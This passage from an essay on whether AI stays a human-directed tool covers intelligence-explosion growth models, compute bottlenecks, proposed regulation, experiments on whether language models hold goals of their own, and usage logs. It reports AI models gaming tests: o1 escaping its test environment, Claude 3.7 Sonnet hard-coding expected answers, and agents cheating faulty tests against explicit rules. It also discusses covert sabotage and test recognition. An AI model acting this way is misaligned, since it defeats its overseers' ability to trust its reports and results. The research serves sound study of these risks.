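The same arithmetic applies to an intelligence explosion. In an illustrative case, each research cycle doubles the capability of a laboratory's AI. The machine work takes nine weeks in the first cycle, and that time halves with each later cycle because the systems doing the work are twice as capable. People spend one week of every cycle on direction, reviewing the results and deciding what the next system should be for.

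| Cycle | Machine work (weeks) | Human direction (weeks) | Length of cycle (weeks) | Weeks since the start | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2× |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 15.5 | 4× |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 | 18.75 | 8× |
| 4 | 1.125 | 1 | 2.125 | 20.875 | 16× |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 | 28 | 1,024× |

Without the week that humans add to each cycle, the cycles would take 9, 4.5, 2.25 weeks and so on. The total never exceeds 18 weeks, however many cycles the laboratory runs, so on paper it completes infinitely many doublings by then, while the laboratory with human direction has completed only two.

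No real system can double infinitely often, so this comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of human direction. The directed laboratory's cycles shorten towards one week, so by the end of a year it would have completed 34 doublings, multiplying capability by about 17 billion. Some physical limit would surely stop either laboratory long before that. A laboratory whose cycles stayed at ten weeks would have completed five doublings, a 32-fold gain. Growth can therefore be explosive by any ordinary standard even when people direct every cycle.

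Setting the purpose only once, at the start, adds even less delay. If people spend a week on it and then leave, the whole series takes 19 weeks instead of 18, so competitors would gain almost nothing by giving up this kind of human direction. But the purpose could turn out to be wrong. The people who chose it would not have seen any of the later systems, and the series might be over by the time they noticed a mistake.

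Repeatedly directing the work gets harder as the machines speed up. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) asks readers to imagine running a company where everyone else works 100 times faster. If the chief executive spends a week on a decision, the staff wait the equivalent of nearly two years for the answer. They will either stand idle or make most of the decisions themselves.

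The week people spend directing each cycle could also change in length. AI might shorten it by preparing good summaries, though people would then depend on the summaries being honest. It would get longer if the systems became harder to understand. If direction took 10% longer in each cycle than in the one before, the laboratory would complete 15 doublings in a year instead of 34.

### What sets the pace

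Economists often model this kind of growth with the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where *A* is capability and *k* is a constant. If *r* is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI developers improve their systems in steps. He calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the *generation time*. When improvement comes in steps, he proves, capability becomes infinite by a definite date only if two conditions hold:

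- The generation times of all the future steps add up to a finite total.
- Capability grows beyond every limit as the steps continue.

In the illustration, the generation times without human direction add up to 18 weeks, so the first condition holds. With human direction, each cycle takes at least a week and the total has no limit, so the condition fails. Larger improvements would not make up for this, because a laboratory would get through only a finite number of cycles by any given date, even if each one made the AI a million times more capable. Very small improvements can be enough if the cycles shorten fast enough. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a similar series in 1985. If computers did the research that doubles their own speed, and the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued,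 all the doublings together would take four years.

Ord thinks generation times very probably have a minimum, for reasons unrelated to human approval. Improving a model's initial training takes months, and developing a new way to make chips takes decades. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those gains seem likely to run out if the model itself stays the same. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off. He warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no explosion in the mathematical sense, would fit ten years of progress into one and could be very dangerous.

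With a minimum of this kind, keeping people involved slows progress much less. If no training run can take less than eight weeks, adding a week for human approval lengthens the shortest possible cycle to nine. Over a year, a laboratory on that cycle would complete five doublings, compared with six for a laboratory that skipped the approval. That advantage is real but tiny compared with the one in the original illustration. The economic case against human involvement therefore depends heavily on how long the rest of the cycle takes.

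A slow step sets the pace only if the process cannot grow without it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, about 0.6% of which were released late. Without the late neutrons, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. Because the reaction needed them to grow, it took two minutes to double. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring the average to 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

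Yudkowsky uses the reactor only as a simple example of feedback, but AI research could pass a similar threshold. As long as the research needs human ideas and judgment to keep accelerating, people set its pace without trying. Once machine work can sustain the growth by itself, people stay involved only if someone insists on it. This is harder than controlling a reactor because, as Yudkowsky also notes, uranium doesn't resist when an engineer inserts a control rod, whereas a company or an AI with a goal may look for a way around an obstacle.

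In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. If a two-week wait replaced the human week in the illustration, the laboratory would complete 17 doublings in a year, while a 60-day wait would allow only four. The real effect would be smaller because older models can continue the research in the meantime. A waiting period also gives people time to examine a model without requiring them to approve it.

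### When computing power is the bottleneck

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas. In a software-only explosion, AI supplies more and more thinking while the number of chips stays the same. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with the equation

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ.

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, and *F* is the research effort that a laboratory gets from computing power *K* and labour *L*. φ measures how much easier or harder ideas become to find as *A* rises. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and θ sets the overall scale. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the laboratory run more copies of the AI on the same chips, so *L* rises with *A*.

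The result depends on how easily labour can substitute for computing power, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. If σ is 2, laboratories respond by using four times as much computing per researcher. If σ is 0, they need the two in fixed proportions and change nothing. Whitfill and Wu derive these conditions for explosive growth:

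- If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when φ + λ > 1. Clever researchers can then make up for scarce computing by designing better experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, it is explosive when φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of computing in research.
- If σ is below 1, it is explosive only when φ > 1. Extra thinking soon stops helping because there aren't enough chips to test the ideas.

If φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so a software-only explosion probably requires σ to be at least 1.

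Amdahl's law is a special case of the same function *F*. Replace computing power with people working at a constant speed of 1, and labour with machines working at speed *s*, and setting σ to one half gives Amdahl's formula, 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). Any σ below 1 produces a ceiling. A step that only people can perform therefore limits growth in the same way as a fixed supply of chips, and both limits depend on whether more machine thinking can substitute for the scarce input.

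Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for computing from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave 2.58, well above the threshold. Their second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, gave −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would rule out an explosion unless φ exceeded 1. Both estimates rely on a rough assumption, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the basic estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. The evidence so far is compatible with either answer.

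A shortage of computing would make the explosive growth that the computer view expects less likely, but it would also mean that human approval slows research less. If AI systems doing research have to wait three weeks for an experiment to finish, people can read the next proposal in that time with little added delay. Speed and approval conflict most if σ is high, because the AI systems can then make progress with few experiments, and human review becomes the bottleneck.

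### The forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks that most of an AI system's intelligence comes from a text predictor that isn't an agent. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory, he compares OpenAI's GPT language models to a forklift, which supplies strength for whatever job its driver chooses. Barak argues that training a model to predict the text in a fixed set of data is very hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. He put the predictor's share of the computing behind GPT-3.5 at 99.9%, with only a light addition to make it a chatbot.

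Barak accepts that people will build agents and need not supervise everything. According to *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, turning a predictor into an agent may take only some extra training or a suitable prompt. Since many agents can use the same predictor, he thinks many agents with competing objectives are more likely than a single dominant one, though he doesn't claim this would be safer.

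This is a good reply to the claim that only an agent can become highly intelligent. It also fits the computer view's claim about generality, because a predictor, like a computer, can serve many purposes chosen by its users. It doesn't help much with the question of human approval, since a thin layer of agency is easy to add and the economic reasons for adding it remain. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

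The layer is also getting thicker. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. On his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel remarked to Amodei that developers were now scaling up reinforcement learning too, although no public rule describes how much the extra computing improves models. Barak's 99.9% is therefore a poor guide to current models. Even when it was accurate, it measured only where the ability came from, but a thin layer can still determine how a model behaves.

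### Limits set by law

Aguirre thinks competition will push people to hand over control whether they want to or not. A military commander whose opponent uses AI to make faster decisions can't do without it, and the AI's advice will keep proving good. Eventually the commander may do little more than click "yes, go ahead". This is a serious threat to human approval, and Aguirre expects people to lose the ability to direct AI as well, because they can't meaningfully control something they no longer understand. He argues that governments can still prevent this by limiting what companies build.

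Aguirre's definition of tool AI depends on how autonomy, generality and capability combine. He considers AI most dangerous when it is high in all three. AlphaGo is extremely capable but plays only Go, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. He accepts a powerful system that answers questions on any subject if it is passive. Tool AI includes some systems that act without step-by-step approval, but Aguirre wants people to keep the important decisions. When a system acts without that approval, he wants its developers to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and to justify that number.

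Aguirre proposes four main measures:

1. Developers would report the computing used by any model above 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 operations per second.
2. Governments would initially cap the computing behind any AI output at 10^27 operations in total, and its speed at 10^20 operations per second. In March 2025, the first cap was higher than any model had reached.
3. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. They could escape this by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
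4. Developers would need licences, with stricter requirements for more capable systems.

He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a few companies make the specialised chips, and the chips can include locks that limit how many can work together.

The liability rule can affect whether a company keeps human review. Suppose a company could save $50 million by dropping review, but dropping it would raise the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, adding $100 million in expected damage. A company that always had to pay for accidents would keep the review. If victims had to prove carelessness, and could do so in only a quarter of cases, the company would expect to pay $25 million and would drop it. Amodei favours this second rule, which is the ordinary standard. He wrote that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and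 that regulation should come on top of this, in a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Neither rule works well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and Aguirre agrees that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for risks that large.

Rules can also remove the disadvantage of being the only careful company. In 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international tools for slowing everyone together. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, writes that OpenAI's own safety framework allows it to relax its requirements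 if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. But companies sometimes slow down despite competition. Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests.

Aguirre concedes that keeping the three properties apart will be difficult. Progress on one tends to bring progress on the others, and a system that is both very capable and very general may be easy to make autonomous. Judging by Barak's forklift example, a user could supply the missing property with a small addition after the regulator has approved the model. A cap on computing avoids this weakness because it limits the model itself, but better algorithms would gradually undermine it. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of frontier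 AI, after four years a model at the cap would be as capable as one that needs 39 times as much computing today. Regulators would have to lower the cap by a factor of 2.5 every year to keep the same systems out of reach.

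## Experiments on whether models have goals of their own

Competition can push companies to let their AI systems act without human approval, but no company wants a system that pursues goals different from the company's. Companies could still end up with one if training produces goals that nobody chose. Researchers have tested language models for signs of such goals, with mixed results.

### Why training might produce drive

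Yudkowsky, who answered Karnofsky's case for tool AI in 2012, later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. The book's online supplement *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that developers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, because they grow AIs instead of crafting them. It also argues that AIs tend to become "more driven" as they are trained to be more effective, whatever their developers intend.

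A program that stops at the first obstacle will solve few hard problems. Training that rewards solutions therefore strengthens persistent behavior, such as trying another route or removing the obstacle. This behavior helps with nearly any goal, so it may carry over to situations the developers never considered.

The supplement's examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote code that returned the answers a test expected instead of solving the problem. Neither Claude's users nor Anthropic wanted it to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect more such behavior as AIs take on longer tasks, which require more initiative.

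The rival hypothesis is that models only do what people ask, sometimes by surprising means. It can explain o1's behavior, because fixing the tests helped the model finish its assignment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior is harder to explain this way, unless the model treated passing the test as the real request. To tell the hypotheses apart, experimenters need cases in which a model could pursue something nobody asked for, or could succeed only by breaking an instruction.

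### From choices to scores

A system with goals should rank outcomes fairly consistently. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models do. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions, swapping the order of the options, and calculated the percentage of the time each model chose one outcome over the other.

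The next step turns the percentages into scores. Each outcome gets an average score μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose the parrot has an average score of 1.2, a coffee mug has 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. A program adjusts all the scores until such predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If a model had chosen haphazardly, no set of scores would predict its choices well.

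Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

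Some of the rankings were disturbing; GPT-4o, for example, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The researchers estimated this by fitting the curve *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b* to its scores for saving *N* people in each country. If *a* is 1 for two countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for the second, one life in the second counts as much as ten in the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences had changed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

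No user or developer asked for these exchange rates. But a consistent ranking is not yet a goal, because a system can rank outcomes without doing anything to bring them about, just as a film critic can rank films without planning to make one.

### Changing the question

The rankings also depend on how researchers ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o and 11 countries. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that allowed it.

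This shows that the forced choice created at least the appearance of a strong preference, but not that GPT-4o would treat the countries equally if it were distributing medicine. Equal value is the answer most people would expect from a well-trained assistant, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny a preference if asked outright.

Smaller changes can also affect models' answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and sometimes reversed the order of the possible answers. This often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers choices between sooner and later rewards in 30 models. A new scenario moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. *When Protection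 Overrides Consequences* (2026) compares 262 questions with paraphrases, including one about whether to deal first with a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Here, however, four models showed no statistically reliable change.

A more demanding test varies how desirable each outcome is. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from *Utility Engineering* and made seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, the versions might describe laws that allow increasing freedom of speech. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, repeating each comparison 20 times. A model with coherent preferences should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative.

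Each model had 3,000 chances (100 ladders times 30 alternatives) to keep the seven versions in order. The average success rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1% with reasoning. Yet when the models saw two versions from the same ladder side by side, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could recognise the order but didn't apply it reliably. Larger models weren't consistently better. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3% with reasoning, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure, and most of the curves moved broadly in one direction. The models therefore had tendencies, but these were much less orderly than the original scores suggested.

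*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) offers an explanation for such inconsistency. Suppose a model contains three rankings, A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, and draws one at random for each answer. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, so its choices form a cycle even though each ranking is coherent. Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures like this often predicted the choices of seven open-weight models better than a single ranking did.

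They suggest that models absorb conflicting values from millions of writers. That may be true for moral dilemmas, but the same method also found the equivalent of nearly five rankings when OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of American cities, even though there is only one correct order. Several rankings can therefore reflect patchy knowledge as well as competing values.

### Whether preferences affect the work

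A model that only chooses between descriptions of tasks doesn't have to do the one it picks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start the tasks they chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job, the models chose the shorter one more often for tedious jobs, such as converting Roman numerals, than for creative jobs that required equally long answers. This difference was larger in more capable models.

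The models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would upset the person asking. This feature lowered a question's Elo rating by 310 points, so models would choose it over an otherwise similar question only about one time in seven. Models were most strongly drawn to what Wang and colleagues call leisure. The researchers first told models to write about anything they liked, then wrote questions that would lead to similar texts. Almost every model preferred these to real questions from the website Quora.

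Wang and colleagues think training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. They also found that coherence increased with capability, in agreement with Mazeika and colleagues but not with Ajayi and colleagues. The results make it harder to claim that models have no leanings beyond their instructions. But the leisure result may simply reflect which answers came most easily to the models, because the researchers built those questions from texts that models readily produce. Also, no model had to abandon an assignment to get the task it preferred.

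Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They derived rankings for seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

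| What the researchers compared | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is statistically indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The models could write better, since they did when the prompt urged them to. This is good evidence that researchers can't infer a motive from a ranking.

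The models did worse work when the outcome was harmful, although nobody had asked them to. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the weaker entries are better evidence of a purpose that developers supplied than of one that arose by itself. The entries do show that a consequence mentioned in a prompt can affect how well a model works.

### Persistence with an assigned goal

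If training makes models driven, they should use all their abilities to reach the goal they are given. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight models in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block repeatedly, but the measurements were typically off by about 10%, so a careful builder would average several for each block.

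A poor tower could mean either low skill or little effort. To separate the two, Everitt and colleagues first tested how well each model estimated a block's height when it had nothing else to do. They then simulated the towers it would build if it used the same skill in the larger task. Goal-directedness is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skill − random result).

Suppose random choices would give a tower of 15 centimetres and full use of the model's skill would give one of 17. If the model builds a tower of 16 centimetres, its score is 0.5. A model with little skill can still score 1 if it does as well as it is able to.

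Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks several times, then moved on after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Developers may have trained models to give short answers or finish quickly, which would discourage careful measuring.

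These models pursued goals less fully than their abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Both were among the newest models tested, as we would expect under the drive hypothesis, but eight models are too few to establish a trend. The models ranked in roughly the same order across different tasks, so goal-directedness may be a fairly general property of a model.

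In later tests, agents persist better in some respects, but still unevenly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent coped with changes to its surroundings that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals could distract it. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tests whether agents keep working until they have completed a required number of items, and even frontier agents had difficulty when that number was high.

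Strong persistence would not by itself make a system a separate agent, because all of these tests give the system its goal. Attempts to find goals inside a network also use supplied goals. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for internal representations of steps such as merging two halves of a sorted list. If a model represents that step, it is tracking what its user asked for.

### Consistent and random failures

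Models also fail at assigned goals, and the pattern of their failures may reveal whether they are pursuing something else. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided errors into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a building manager wants a room at 20 degrees. One system always sets it to 23. Its average setting is 3 degrees too high, so its squared error of 9 is all bias. Another system sets it to 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Its average setting is right, but each setting is 3 degrees off, so its average squared error of 9 is all variance. The first system behaves as if it had the wrong goal, while the second is merely unreliable. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

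The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were less consistent than its shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were at least as random as the smaller models', although this trend was noisy.

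Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures on hard tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against the idea that a model becomes more single-minded the longer it works. Averaging several attempts made the errors less random, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

The measure has two weaknesses as a test for hidden goals. It is a share of total error, so it can rise even as a model becomes safer. If bias² falls from 10 to 0.2 and variance falls from 10 to 1.8, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%. More seriously, it can make occasional purposeful behaviour look random. Suppose an agent skilfully sabotages 30% of its assignments and completes the rest correctly. If sabotage counts as an error of 1, the average error is 0.3, of which 0.09 is bias² and 0.21 is variance. So 70%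 of the error would count as incoherent, although each act of sabotage was deliberate.

### Cheating that nobody requested

A model can also break a rule to succeed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

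Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so a correct program would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could follow the instructions by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the problem. Some cheated instead, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

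When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents started with an empty record and without the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

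Cheating then spread through a shared record of the team's work. Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record cheated. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% did when the record showed that the system had accepted it.

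Vaid proposes that the cheat may have spread because the label acted as permission and because the record supplied working code. Both probably contributed, since an accepted cheat spread most but a rejected one still spread. The instructions explicitly forbade the behaviour, so the result is clear evidence against the claim that models do only what people ask. It also partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, since the agents broke a rule to get a passing result.

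However, the tendency was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also linked 256 agents in networks where each could see six neighbours' work. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. In networks working on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### A bad score or a lasting goal

A system may cheat on a test because people rewarded the wrong thing, rather than because it has a goal of its own. Hägele and colleagues therefore divide bias into two parts. If a manager wants 20 degrees, training gives the highest reward for 22, and the system settles at 23, then 2 degrees of the error come from the badly specified reward and 1 from the system's departure from it. They assumed the rewards for their own tasks were well specified, but worry that bad rewards could become the main source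 of error as models get better at pursuing them.

A system that exploits a bad score and a system with a lasting goal may behave identically until something changes:

| Change | System that exploits a bad score | System with a lasting goal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fixes the scoring | The shortcut no longer pays | It looks for another way to reach its goal |
| A new task begins with no memory of the last | It cheats if the new scoring has a similar flaw | It pursues the same goal if the new task allows it |
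| The task offers something that doesn't affect the score | It has no reason to take it | It takes whatever serves its goal |

Vaid's experiments are relevant to the second row. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem also had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the increase in cheating therefore disappeared without the earlier conversation, as one would expect if the agents were responding to their surroundings.

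This doesn't rule out a lasting goal of getting work accepted. An agent with that goal would cheat more after learning that cheating works, so its behaviour can change while its goal stays the same. Copying rejected cheats fits that goal less well. Vaid's agents ran on models that had finished training, so nothing they saw could change the models permanently. But Vaid cites earlier studies in which cheating that models learned during training spread to unrelated tasks. A badly specified reward can therefore cause a lasting disposition, and fixing the score afterwards may not remove it.

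None of these experiments found a model that pursued one unrequested outcome across different tasks, even when doing so made its assigned work somewhat worse. They found that models preferred some tasks to others, persisted unevenly, and showed a readiness to cheat that depended heavily on circumstances. These tendencies are more than the rival hypothesis allows, but much less than secretly collecting computing power.

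### What laboratory tests can miss

Small samples can't rule out rare behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in any of 84 cases, but if the cases were independent, its true rate of cheating could be as high as about 3.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 35,000 cheats. A single serious failure could matter more than all of these, and it might occur only in circumstances that no experimenter thought to include.

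Most of the tests are also short and give the model little to gain. An agent that stacks five blocks has no use for money or extra servers, so its behaviour reveals little about how it would act during months of work with access to both. Results from one model may also not apply to its successor, particularly if AI systems take over more of the training.

Models can sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and many of these experiments look like tests. For example, real sponsors rarely offer to save lives in return for a good essay. A model that recognises an experiment might behave especially well, or it might treat a faulty programming test as a harmless puzzle and cheat more than it would at work. Researchers therefore can't correct for recognition just by assuming that the model's real behaviour is worse.

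A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when the tests find nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model with such a goal would reveal it in half of all tests. If 20 independent tests find no sign of a hidden goal, the chance falls to about one in ten million. But if the model recognised most of the tests and revealed its goal in only 5% of them, the same results would lower the chance only to about 4%. Researchers would therefore learn more from a few tests that look like ordinary work to the model than from many that it recognises.

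## How much direction people give to deployed AI

Tests that look like ordinary work are hard to build, but companies that sell AI have logs of real work. These logs record millions of requests, what the model did in response, and whether a person stepped in. Although they are poor evidence about hidden goals, they are much better evidence about how much direction and approval people give, because in a laboratory test the experimenter decides how much of each the model gets.

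### What people ask for

Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on OpenAI's consumer plans. About 49% of the messages were "asking" (seeking information or advice). Another 40% were "doing" (requesting something the user could use, such as an email or a piece of code). The other 11% were neither. Among messages about work, 56% were "doing".

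Dividing uses into "asking" and "doing" doesn't separate tools from agents, because most of the "doing" also left the final step to a person. When a chatbot drafts an email, for example, the user still decides whether to send it.

Anthropic divides conversations differently in its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude. It calls a conversation *automated* if the user hands over a task with little further input, and *augmented* if the user works on it with Claude. Anthropic (2026) found that 52% of conversations on the Claude.ai website were augmented in November 2025 and 45% were automated. The augmented share was 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Anthropic also found that automated use was dominant in November among customers who connect their own software to Claude through its programming interface, or API.

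Neither share measures who sets the purpose. Someone who types "translate this document" and leaves has chosen the purpose just as much as someone who argues over every sentence. Conversation logs will almost always show a person setting the purpose, because a conversation normally enters the log only when a person types a request. The logs can also show how much people leave to the machine after that.

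How much direction people give depends partly on the product. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, the average was higher in Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work. The median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code. The overall gap in autonomy was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it came from people delegating more of the same tasks. Among conversations with Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points. A company can therefore change how much direction people give without making its models more capable.

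### Deciding what to do and how to do it

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

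This supports the computer view's claim about direction, though less fully than the film studio example does, because rendering software makes none of the planning decisions, while Claude made about 30% of them. Some of these decisions can change what the user gets. For example, an agent might decide that a program is finished once it handles typical inputs, and the program may then fail for people who enter unusual ones.

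A typical session had about four prompts, and each led to around ten actions by Claude. Experts let Claude do more per prompt than novices did. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. An expert was someone who knew the subject of the task, whether or not they could program, such as an accountant who specified exactly how a script should reconcile two sets of books.

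Novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people of intermediate skill or better. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached that standard 15% of the time and novices 4%. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, value and subject, so it is less likely that experts did better by choosing easier jobs. Unlike a grandmaster who overrules a chess program, people who know a subject seem to add something that Claude can't yet supply for itself. They also need fewer instructions to do so, which means a long stretch of unsupervised work can result from good direction rather than neglect.

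### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

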